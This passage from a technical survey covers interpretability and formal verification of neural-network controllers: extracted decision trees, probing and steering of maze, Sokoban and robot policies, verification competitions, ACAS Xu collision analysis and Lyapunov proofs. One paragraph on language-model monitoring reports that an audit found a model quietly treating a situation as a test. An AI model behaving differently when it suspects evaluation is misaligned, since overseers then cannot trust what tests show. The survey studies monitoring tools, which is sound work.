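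Bastani and colleagues devised two repairs. One changed the controller by adding a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action in the dangerous region. The other changed the plant by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9, and left the tree as it was. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses. This comes very close to passing the forecasting test for both kinds of change. But the forecast needed the solver and an exact model of the game as well as a readable tree. Bastani and colleagues could not attempt the same proof for Atari Pong because they had no such model.

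An extracted tree imitates the old network, so it no longer serves as an explanation after retraining. Engineers can run VIPER again, but the new tree may look quite different even if the network's behaviour has barely changed. At each branch, the fitting program picks the question that best separates the actions. If two questions are nearly tied, a few altered labels can change which one it picks and rearrange everything below.

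### The case for readable controllers

One way around this is to install the tree and discard the network. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. People making high-stakes decisions may not know which cases those are. Rudin therefore urged engineers to use models that are readable from the start. She also disputed the common belief that such models must be less accurate, especially where the inputs are a modest number of meaningful measurements.

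Many industrial controllers have inputs like that, and the Pong and pole-balancing results support her on accuracy. But they also show that readable policies can be hard to train directly. On the pole task, a method that trained a tree directly scored only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 runs, whereas VIPER first trained a network and then extracted a three-node tree with a perfect score. Meta's readable bidding formula also needed large networks during training.

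If the tree is the controller, an engineer can read it to see exactly how an edit changes the action in each state. But the engineer usually wants to know what the plant will do, and the tree doesn't contain that information.

Suppose the reactor, whose deviation from the target temperature grows by a fifth at each step, is controlled by a decision tree with a single test. If the temperature is above the target, the controller lowers it by 1 degree, and otherwise it raises it by 1 degree. This works for deviations under 5 degrees. A larger deviation grows by more than the 1-degree correction at each step, and the reactor runs away. Weakening the correction to 0.9 degrees lowers the limit to 4.5 degrees. Neither limit appears in the tree, because the limit depends on how fast the deviation grows as well as on the size of the correction.

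Even within the limit, the temperature eventually stays within a degree of the target but never settles. The gap between two nearby runs grows by 20 percent per step as long as both are on the same side of the target. An engineer can easily forecast the range but is unlikely to forecast the temperature at a given minute. This sensitivity comes from feedback, and making the policy readable does not reduce it.

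Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree that earned a perfect score for balancing a pole, yet neither the tree nor the network it came from was stable, because the score required only that the pole stay above a certain height. To get stability, they extracted a new tree from a conventional controller designed with the plant's equations. Readable policies are still the better choice when they perform well enough, because they leave only the plant's behavior for the engineer to work out.

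### Finding goals and plans inside a network

When no small tree performs a task well, researchers search the network itself for activity that corresponds to something meaningful. They then alter that activity and check whether the behaviour changes as expected.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a policy trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the policy sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the maze, and 11 of them tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing the activity in those 11 channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the policy's preferred action at a key junction in 40 percent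 of cases, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value could send the policy to a chosen part of the maze. This did not always work, and moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. A forecast based only on the 11 channels would miss them.

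Mini and colleagues also predicted whether the policy would go to the cheese without looking inside the network. Using three distances in the maze, they were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. The pattern mostly held across more than a dozen policies trained with the cheese in other regions. This is good evidence that some findings about behaviour still hold after retraining, but Mini and colleagues traced the cheese-tracking channels in only one network.

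The most detailed work of this kind concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planning procedure. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that use the network's internal activity to predict where the player will move and which way it will push each box. The predictions for the whole board formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

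They then tried to change the plan in 400 purpose-built levels, half for the player and half for boxes, each with a short route and a long one. They altered the internal activity to mark the short route as unused and to start the player or a box on the long one. The player took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on the layer they altered. Boxes took it in 56 to 81 percent. Random changes of similar size succeeded about 30 percent of the time for the player and between 4 and 32 percent for boxes.

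Ordinary hard levels gave weaker results. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a probe that predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. However, altering the network's internal activity to change a box's direction worked only 49 percent of the time on average. This rose to 82.5 percent when a case counted as a success if any sensible alternative direction worked. For the player's direction, the average was 7 percent, although the probe predicted that reasonably well too. The network often formed a better plan as soon as the interference stopped.

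These figures matter for configuration changes because they show that a probe can predict the behavior of an unaltered network very well and still predict poorly what the network will do once someone alters it.

### A forecast from the weights

Members of the same group later worked out how the weights build the plan (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). Certain channels store a direction for each square of the board. Small blocks of weights extend a route one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls contribute negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it. Where two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

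The network usually takes the shorter of two routes, but this account of its mechanism implies that it should prefer whichever connects first. To test this, the researchers started it with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares to connect. It chose the longer route. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, it chose the shorter.

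They also used the account to choose how to change the weights. The network had trained on boards 10 squares wide and failed on some much larger ones, because the signal that marks a route faded with distance. Suppose, as a simplification, that the signal keeps 90 percent of its strength from one square to the next. After 10 squares 35 percent is left, and after 40 only 1.5 percent. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 would raise the factor from 0.9 to 1.08, so the signal would no longer fade.

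In the real network, multiplying the weights that maintain its internal state by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide, where it had previously failed above 15. It also solved a level enlarged to 40 by 40. With larger multipliers, plans got stuck on wrong routes and activity elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. The paper is inconsistent about the multiplier at which these failures begin. In the main text, the network solves a 40-by-40 level at 1.4, but in the appendix it gets stuck at 1.4.

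This is the strongest example here of an explanation that predicts the effect of a weight change in a neural network. The researchers correctly predicted which weights to change and in which direction. But they had to find the safe amount by trial, and scaling other sets of weights that the explanation also identified worked less well.

The main structures reappeared in four more networks trained with different seeds, so the explanation largely holds after that kind of retraining, but researchers had to locate the individual channels again in each network. All five networks had the same design and learned the same game, which is a much narrower test than retraining on new plant data or with a new reward.

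The account is also incomplete, even though this network is one of the best understood of its size. Of its 96 channels, 21 have no clear interpretation. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the player by one square, or slightly reshaping an obstacle, can switch the network to another plan for no reason they can identify.

### Steering a robot from the inside

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to vision-language-action models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) took the fixed vector that each unit in certain layers contributes and translated it into words from the model's vocabulary. They then picked groups of units whose words related to "fast" or "slow" and held those units at a set level while a simulated robot worked. Across ten tasks, the "fast" groups made the arm move 27.7 percent further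 on average than the "slow" groups. The effect ranged from slightly negative to large, depending on the number of units and the level.

Changing how a robot moves is only useful if the robot still does its job. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), strong steering at a fixed level cut task success to as low as 1.8 percent. The paper's method instead measured the robot's movement and kept adjusting the steering level, using the same sort of formula that industrial controllers use. Success then stayed near its unsteered level of around 71 percent, and a learned adjustment rule raised it to 76 percent when the steering targeted speed. The need for constant correction suggests that an engineer cannot tell from the label "fast" how much steering the robot can take.

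Steering can also transfer to new conditions. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) describes a change to internal activity that makes a navigation policy reason before it acts. The researchers worked out the change in simulation and applied it to a real robot with a different camera, where the success rate rose from 37.2 to 74.4 percent. However, they ran the ordinary policy first and steered only after an operator recognised a failure, so part of the gain may come from the second chance.

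*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) steers a policy by pushing its internal activity toward patterns recorded in successful runs. In steered runs that still failed, the activity either shifted only partway or returned to the pattern typical of failures. *RoboIRS* (2026) notes that COAST's tests used partly trained policies on tasks from the original benchmark, and aims to help finished policies cope with altered tasks. All of these methods try to improve behaviour after something has gone wrong or is likely to, and none of them predicts how a new camera position will affect an unmodified policy.

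### What retraining leaves in place

Häon and colleagues compared the concepts inside a version of the robot model π0 before and after fine-tuning on recordings from a particular robot setup. Nearly all of the largest changes involved the symbols that the model uses for robot movements. Concepts related to ordinary words changed only modestly. An engineer's labels for the word-related concepts may therefore remain valid after an update. But the connection between "slow" and the arm's motion could still have changed, and a forecast would depend on that connection. Häon and colleagues did not compare the effect of steering before and after this fine-tuning.

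Retraining can also make a network harder to interpret without changing what it does. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested four interpretability techniques on 61 language models trained to have known quirks. How well the techniques worked depended strongly on the training objective and on how the training data was generated, even when the quirks were equally strong. A technique that worked on a controller before retraining might therefore fail afterwards, and the engineer could mistake that failure for a change in behaviour.

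Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ran the experiment that best matches the problem of retraining. They trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks where more than one rule gave perfect answers on familiar data. The rules gave different answers on unfamiliar data, much like the reactor controllers that differ only below the target. A network's attention patterns record how strongly it draws on each part of its input. Using only the patterns from familiar data, Li and colleagues successfully predicted which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar data.

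The patterns could predict the behaviour without causing it. Li and colleagues disabled them and found that some had been working against the rule they predicted. A forecast can therefore succeed without a correct account of the mechanism.

An engineer with several retrained candidates might be able to use this to reject bad ones before installation. This is less than predicting what retraining will produce, because the new network must exist before anyone can inspect it. The engineer would probably need many earlier networks with known behaviour to learn which patterns to look for, and the results on the 61 language models suggest that those patterns might not carry over to a different training method.

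### Turning internal activity into text

The largest efforts to understand neural networks concern language models, and two leading laboratories have scaled back their ambitions for complete explanations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, toward safety work that can produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, though its team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

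*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools. One language model turns a snapshot of internal activity into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand, though the descriptions did become more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool helped reveal cases where the model was treating a situation as a test without saying so, and the researchers confirmed these findings by other methods.

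This kind of audit investigates what a model has done or is doing. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will shape future models, which is much closer to what an engineer planning a change needs. He presents this as a need, however, not as an existing capability.

The method would be hard to apply to most controllers. Both of its parts start as copies of the language model under study, and a copy of a network that sets two valves could not read or write text. The method might suit robot policies built on language models, where an operator could at least learn from a description such as "reaching for the cup" that the robot has misunderstood its instruction.

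## What formal verification proves about a fixed controller

Formal verification can show that a network obeys a rule even when nobody can explain how the network works. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the system must always or never do, such as "the valve never opens more than halfway". A program then tries to prove that the specification holds for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has tested. The proof applies only to the exact network that the program analysed.

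### Proving a limit on one output

Take the tiny network

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x)

with x between -1 and 1, and suppose that y must never exceed 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, works out the smallest and largest value of each part. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This is true, but it doesn't prove the limit of 1.5. The calculation allows both units to be fully on at once, which never happens.

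Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. When x is between 0 and 1, the second unit is off, so y lies between 0 and 1. When x is between -1 and 0, the first unit is off, and y again lies between 0 and 1. The two halves cover every permitted x, so y never exceeds 1 and the specification holds.

The leading tools use a tighter method called linear bound propagation. Where a unit could be on or off, the program encloses its output between straight lines. For x between -1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(-x) never rises above (1 - x)/2. Adding the two gives

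y ≤ (1 + x)/2 + (1 - x)/2 = 1.

The x terms cancel, so this proves the limit without any splitting. Interval bounds cannot do this because they discard how each unit depends on x. In a network with several layers, the program substitutes the lines for one layer into those for the next until it has bounded the output by linear formulas in the inputs. Over a box of inputs, such a formula is largest at a corner, which is easy to find.

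Straight lines can still be too loose. Suppose a valve opens in proportion to x and stops at half:

y = ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 0.5).

Interval bounds prove only that y is at most 1. To compute linear bounds, the program needs a line that stays below the second ReLU, because the network subtracts that ReLU's output. Any line a(x - 0.5) with a between 0 and 1 works, and the best choice, a = 0.5, proves that y is at most 0.75. After a split at x = 0, both units are off in the left half, so y is 0. In the right half, the first unit equals x, so choosing a = 1 gives an upper bound of x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5, which is the true maximum of y.

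Branch and bound automates the splitting:

1. The program computes bounds for the whole input range.
2. If the bounds prove the specification for a piece of the range, the program sets that piece aside.
3. If they don't, it looks for a counterexample, an actual input that violates the specification.
4. If it finds none, it splits the piece and treats each part separately. It can cut an input's range in two, or consider one unit first as on and then as off.

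For ReLU networks, a well-designed search of this kind eventually ends in a proof or a counterexample, at least in exact arithmetic. But 30 undecided units can produce more than a billion on-off patterns, so whether the search finishes in time depends largely on the quality of the bounds. *(DNN)²* (Rosen, 2026) describes a tighter type of bound that takes more computation. This bound consistently improved on a standard method and often matched the exact answer.

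### Following the loop through time

A limit on a single action gives little information about where the plant will end up. To find that out, a program has to compute the reachable set, meaning all the states the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states. The program bounds the network's actions over the starting set, works out every state the plant could enter next, and repeats the calculation from those states.

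Computing the exact set of states a system can reach is usually too hard, so tools compute an over-approximation, which contains every state in the exact set and possibly others. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the real system never reaches one, provided the plant model is right. If it does contain one, the controller may be faulty or the over-approximation may be too loose.

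Loose bounds can widen very quickly. In the reactor with k = 0.5, a starting deviation between -1 and 1 gives an action between -0.5 and 0.5. A program that doesn't track which action goes with which temperature must add the two extremes, 1.2 × 1 + 0.5, so it puts the next deviation between -1.7 and 1.7. The true range is -0.7 to 0.7, because the controller always pushes against the deviation. After ten steps, the program's range reaches 202 degrees in each direction, while the true range has shrunk to 0.03.

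Better tools therefore keep track of how the action depends on the state x, for example by describing the action as -0.5x plus or minus a small error e. Each step of the calculation then adds only e. The loop shrinks or amplifies this error just as it would a real disturbance, so the growth bound for two policies applies here too. If a loop amplifies small differences, it is therefore also hard to prove anything about its behavior over a long run.

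Tools can reduce e by dividing the starting set into small boxes and following each one separately. This works well with two or three state variables. With six variables, dividing each range into ten parts gives a million boxes.

### How good the tools are on single networks

Researchers have compared neural network verification tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round. Each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unresolved task earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost.

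The main part of the 2025 competition had 16 groups of tasks. The best tool in each group received 100 points and the others received a proportional share, so the highest possible total was 1,600. The next round had 13 tools and 3,618 tasks. The organisers presented its results in July 2026, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

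| Tool | Score in 2025 | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 3 | 3 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 4 | 6 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 5 | 5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 6 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 7 | 12 |

The scoring compares tools only with each other, so the winner's score means that it was the best or nearly the best in every group, not that it solved 98 percent of the tasks. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the strongest tools have converged on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, running on graphics processors.

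Vibecheck, a new tool, finished second in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It combines most of the known techniques with a search procedure that may be new. SuperSimple, another new tool, searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds, but never splits anything. It still finished ninth, which suggests that many tasks don't need the most advanced methods.

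The networks range from a few hundred weights to 138 million. The largest classifies photographs, and its specifications allow changes to anything from one pixel to all of them. Other tasks are closer to control. In one group, networks predict how to run a power grid, and the question is how badly their predictions could break the limits on voltage, generation and line load.

Verification tools can be wrong. SobolBox reports that a specification holds when an extensive search finds no violation, which is not a proof. In 2025 it gave 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the count rose to 437 when the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. α,β-CROWN gave no such answers under either rule. Some tasks exist only to catch these errors. In one group, every network has a hidden counterexample, so a tool that reports a proof almost certainly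 has a bug.

### How good they are in a closed loop

Another annual competition, ARCH-COMP, tests networks together with the plants they control. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 benchmarks, including cruise control, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. The networks are much smaller than the largest in VNN-COMP. Each has at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

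The table shows a selection of the results, with times in seconds. A dash means that the tool has no listed result.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 | proved, 0.1 |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | proved, 4.1 | violated, 0.03 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unresolved | proved, 67 | proved, 825 | – |
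| Airplane | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | violated, 1.9 | – |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | smaller starting set only | – |
| Cart-pole | smaller starting set only, 227 | unresolved | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unresolved | – | smaller starting set only | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | not proved | – |
| Navigation, controller trained on sets | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 7.6 | proved, 33 |

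No tool is best on every problem. CORA proved the quadrotor safe in half a minute, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove it safe only from starting ranges a hundredth as wide. Of the three, only CORA failed on the double pendulum.

In the docking task, the spacecraft's permitted speed depends on its distance from the target. Simulated runs stayed orderly, but CORA's reachable set grew so large that CORA could not prove anything. JuliaReach succeeded only after the range of starting speeds was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit, since the plant and the network are fairly simple. The margin is also very small. In the tightest starting state, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 against a limit of 0.403, so an over-approximation that adds 2 percent to the speed exceeds the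 limit.

The cart-pole task is hard for another reason, its number of steps. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so a tool has to pass its set of possible states through the network 500 times. CORA completed all 500 passes after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40 percent of its width, which leaves about 2.6 percent of the original starting set.

These results have hardly changed since 2025, except that JuliaReach has become faster. Closed-loop verification works for small networks over short runs, and when it fails to prove safety, the reason is often that the calculation is too loose rather than that the controller is faulty. The tools also find real faults quickly. All three tools tested on the airplane controller took only seconds to find a run that violates its specification.

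### The collision-avoidance networks

The most heavily studied networks in this field belong to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid others. Its designers first computed a table that scores five options for each situation: turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or carry on. At about two gigabytes, the table was too large for practical flight computers. Another team trained 45 small networks to imitate it, and these took up only 2.4 megabytes (Jia and Rinard, 2021, *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*).

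Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The system selects a network based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Researchers wrote ten specifications for the networks, which became the standard benchmark and are still used in VNN-COMP. Four specifications apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, making 186 tasks. Early tools sometimes needed days for a single task, whereas the 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds.

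One specification requires the network to advise a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Proving that the network meets this specification does not show that the aircraft will miss each other, because the turn could come too late or the advice could change a few seconds later.

Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They made generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows the advice instantly, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. Their method rounds the state before the network receives it, for instance to the nearest 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. All states that round to the same values form a cell and get the same advice, so the network needs to run only once per cell.

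The analysis runs backwards from the collision:

1. The program divides all near collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude, into about 1.27 million pieces.
2. For each piece, it computes exactly which states could have led there one second earlier.
3. It runs the networks on the rounded versions of those states and keeps the cells in which they would have given the advice that leads to the near collision.
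4. It repeats this, second by second, until no states are left or until the aircraft are beyond the system's range of about 60,000 feet.

If no states are left for any piece, the rounded system is safe. If the program gets back to a state beyond the range, it has found a dangerous encounter, which it replays with the original networks, without rounding. If the original networks avoid the collision, the program tries again with finer rounding.

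With the coarse rounding above, the program usually found a near collision within a minute, and the original networks produced it too. In one case, the drone was already moving clear of a faster aircraft behind it, and the advice turned it back into the other's path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, as the angle to the other aircraft passed from -180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction, but the network received a very different number, and Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

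They then looked for conditions under which the system is safe. The program proved in about 32 minutes that the rounded system never has a near collision when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, it found a near collision with the original networks.

Random simulation would have found some of these cases but not others. Among encounters at the same altitude, about one simulated run in 88,000 ended in a near collision. When the aircraft also approached each other vertically, the rate was about one in 21 million, so a batch of 1.5 million runs would usually have found no near collisions.

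This is good evidence that the networks are opaque, because researchers had analysed them for years, with access to every weight, before Bak and Tran found these encounters. But the fault may lie partly in the original table, which the networks imitate. The results also concern an early prototype, not a system in service.

Jia and Rinard had used rounding earlier on single networks. They rounded each input to a value in the table, which left 860,672 possible inputs for a network. Running a small network on all of them took 0.4 seconds on one processor core, and running a larger one took 0.9 seconds. The outputs from these runs are enough to check any specification about single pieces of advice. Checking one specification that covered only 60 rounded inputs took 0.002 seconds for the larger network, compared with 171 seconds for a conventional tool.

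The check only requires running the network, so engineers can do it on the actual chip, and rounding errors in the arithmetic cannot invalidate the result. It also takes little enough computation to repeat after every retraining. But the number of combinations of input values grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten values for each of five inputs give 100,000 combinations, while ten values for each pixel of even a tiny camera image give far more than any computer could try.

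### What no tool can decide

Some questions about learned controllers have no efficient general answer. Checking whether a ReLU network obeys a simple specification is NP-complete, so all known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Questions about the closed loop are harder still. Deciding whether a loop is stable is in general NP-hard even when the controller contains just one neuron, as Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) note in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification...*

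With more neurons, the question has no general solution at all. Korda (2021) proves in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* that stability is undecidable for a linear plant with a ReLU controller. This means that no program can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs. The proof starts from an older result about systems that follow a linear rule but limit every variable to between -1 and 1. A ReLU network can reproduce that limit exactly:

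limit(x) = ReLU(x + 1) - ReLU(x - 1) - 1.

For x = 0.3 the formula gives 1.3 - 0 - 1 = 0.3, and for x = 5 it gives 6 - 4 - 1 = 1. A program that could decide stability for every ReLU controller could therefore also decide stability for every system of the older kind, which is impossible.

The theorem strongly supports the opacity claim, because it applies even to someone who knows every weight and the exact plant. But it does not show that opacity is particular to machine learning, since the older systems contain no neural network, only variables that hit a limit, as many ordinary valves and motors do. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and Korda's own method works on examples with up to 50 state variables and several hundred neurons.

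### What a proof takes for granted

A proof about a closed loop is only as reliable as its model of the plant, as the reactor with k = 0.25 showed. Engineers can guard against a wrong model by proving stability for a range of plants. If the growth could be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent, any k between 0.3 and 2.1 keeps all of them stable. This narrows the choice of k, and the true plant still has to lie within the range.

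The ARCH-COMP results include an example of this dependence. The tool immrax assumes that a controller reacts continuously, but in the benchmarks it acts at fixed intervals, every 0.05 seconds for the single pendulum. Three other tools proved that the pendulum controller meets its specification, while immrax found that it does not. The network and the pendulum were the same, so the verdict changed only because of the assumed timing.

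The other example is a vertical version of the collision-avoidance system, which advises pilots to climb or descend. Pilots can accelerate more or less strongly when following the advice. For one of the four starting climb rates, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always picks the worst one. Both results are correct under their own assumptions, so an airline would need to know which assumption fits its pilots.

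Specifications can also omit important requirements. The cruise-control task covers one scenario, in which the car ahead brakes, and ends after five seconds. In the traffic experiment, the policy that parked on the ramp forever would satisfy a specification that only required the car never to collide. Engineers who change a controller and prove the old specification again confirm that the dangers it lists are still absent, but they don't rule out faults it omits.

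Specifications are especially hard to write for camera inputs. Nobody can write a formula that defines which sets of pixel values show a pedestrian, so researchers usually start with one image and allow small changes to it. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers a moving camera, but its movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and the two-degree turn that could make a gripper miss a cup is 8,000 times as large as that rotation.

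Another approach is to train a second network that generates camera images. In a benchmark about an aircraft taxiing on the ground, the image generator takes four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The researchers connected the generator to the controller, so the verification tool has only those four inputs to handle. This makes proofs possible, but they cover only the images that the generator can produce. If real rain or glare looks different, the proof does not apply, much as it would not if the plant model were wrong.

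### Training controllers for provability

These limits apply to controllers that engineers train first and try to verify afterwards. A common reply is that training can favour controllers that are easy to verify, and the two navigation controllers in ARCH-COMP show this effect. Both steer a simulated robot around an obstacle to a goal and have two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. One learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, from single states. For the other, the training program passed sets of neighbouring states through the network and adjusted the weights to suit each set as a whole.

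CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets, which is about 180 times faster. The speed-up with CROWN-Reach was only about sixfold, and JuliaReach could verify the set-trained controller but not the standard one. Training on sets clearly helped with every tool that was run on both controllers, but one pair of controllers is not enough to tell how large the benefit usually is.

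Engineers can also train a proof of stability along with the controller, in the form of a Lyapunov function V that assigns a number to each state. V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and every step of the closed loop must lower it. The plant then has to approach the target, much as a ball rolling downhill ends up at the bottom of a bowl.

For the reactor, V = x² is sufficient, where x is the deviation from the target. Suppose the controller pushes back by 0.5 per degree above the target and by 0.3 per degree below it. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 0.7 above the target or 0.9 below it, so V falls by 51 or 19 percent. Because V falls at every step, this proves stability for all time, while a reachable set covers only the steps that a tool has computed.

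A Lyapunov function may be valid only near the target. Suppose the controller uses 0.5 per degree on both sides of the target, but the valve can change the temperature by at most one degree per step. V = x² then falls only when the deviation is under 5 degrees, as with the reactor's decision tree. Control engineers call this range the region of attraction, and a larger one makes the guarantee more useful.

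For a real network, Korda's method searches for V among polynomials, using a standard type of optimisation. If it finds one, the loop is stable, but a failed search doesn't show that the loop is unstable. Detailleur and colleagues extended the approach to networks with memory and to smooth alternatives to the ReLU. They also made the search enlarge the region of attraction directly.

The Lyapunov function V can also be a neural network. One group of VNN-COMP tasks includes a controller for a simplified quadrotor and a Lyapunov function trained with it. A tool has to prove that V falls throughout a given region, which is the same kind of problem as proving the limit on y above. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team reported that a new way of discarding parts of the search cut the running time for such proofs by more than half.

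Another group of tasks, called cersyve, covers safety certificates, which are networks that mark out a region the plant never leaves and in which it never breaks a safety rule. Tools have to check the certificate over the whole permitted state space, not just near a few examples. The accompanying software can use failed checks to guide further training, which improves the network where the proof failed.

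Formal verification is convincing for controllers that read a few measurements from a plant with known equations. The cersyve plants have two to six state variables, and the quadrotor task has six inputs. Verification still needs a good model of the plant. The quadrotor proof applies strictly to a small ReLU network that approximates the quadrotor's equations and is easier to analyse. Verification does not help much with camera-based robot policies, because nobody has an adequate specification for them.

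A Lyapunov function also proves stability only for the controller it was checked against. If the reactor's engineers reduce the controller's response to deviations below the target from 0.3 to 0.15, those deviations grow by 5 percent per step and V = x² rises instead of falling. After any retraining, the engineers therefore have to recheck the old proof or find a new one.

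## Verifying an update to a controller

A proof covers only one exact network, so it no longer applies if even the last decimal place of a single weight changes, however harmless the change. The engineer can run the verification tool again, but the tool can be slow or fail, as it did with some of the ARCH-COMP controllers.

A new proof can show that the updated controller still meets the old specification, but not how its behavior has changed within those limits. For example, if the specification requires a reactor to stay within 5 degrees of its target temperature, a controller that keeps it within 0.1 degrees passes, and so does one that lets it vary by 4 degrees.

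Engineers have one advantage when verifying an update, because the new network usually resembles one they have already verified. Some researchers use this resemblance to bound the difference between the two networks, or to reuse parts of the old proof. Others prepare for updates by certifying a whole region of weights, or by designing the controller so that no choice of weights can make the loop unstable.

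### Bounding the difference between two networks

Suppose an update changes a network from ReLU(x) to 1.01 ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1. Both networks receive the same x, so their outputs differ by 0.01 ReLU(x), which is at most 0.01. A tool that bounds each network separately computes a range of 0 to 1 for the old output and 0 to 1.01 for the new one. Subtracting these ranges allows a gap as large as 1.01, as if the new network could receive x = 1 while the old one received x = 0.

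Differential verification computes this gap directly, one layer at a time. Let a be a value inside the old network and a′ the matching value in the new one, and let w and w′ be the weights that multiply them. Then

w′a′ - wa = w′(a′ - a) + (w′ - w)a.

The first term is the gap from the previous layer multiplied by the new weight, and the second is the effect of the weight change. If the next layer multiplies by 2 in the old network and by 2.02 in the new one, the gap is at most 2.02 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.0402. Computing each network's range separately would give a bound of 2.0402 on the gap.

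A ReLU never widens the gap between corresponding units in the old and new networks. If both units are on, the gap passes through unchanged, and if both are off, it becomes zero. Where the verification program cannot determine whether a unit is on, it bounds the gap above and below with straight lines, as in bound propagation. If the final bound is too loose, the program splits the input range and repeats the analysis on each part.

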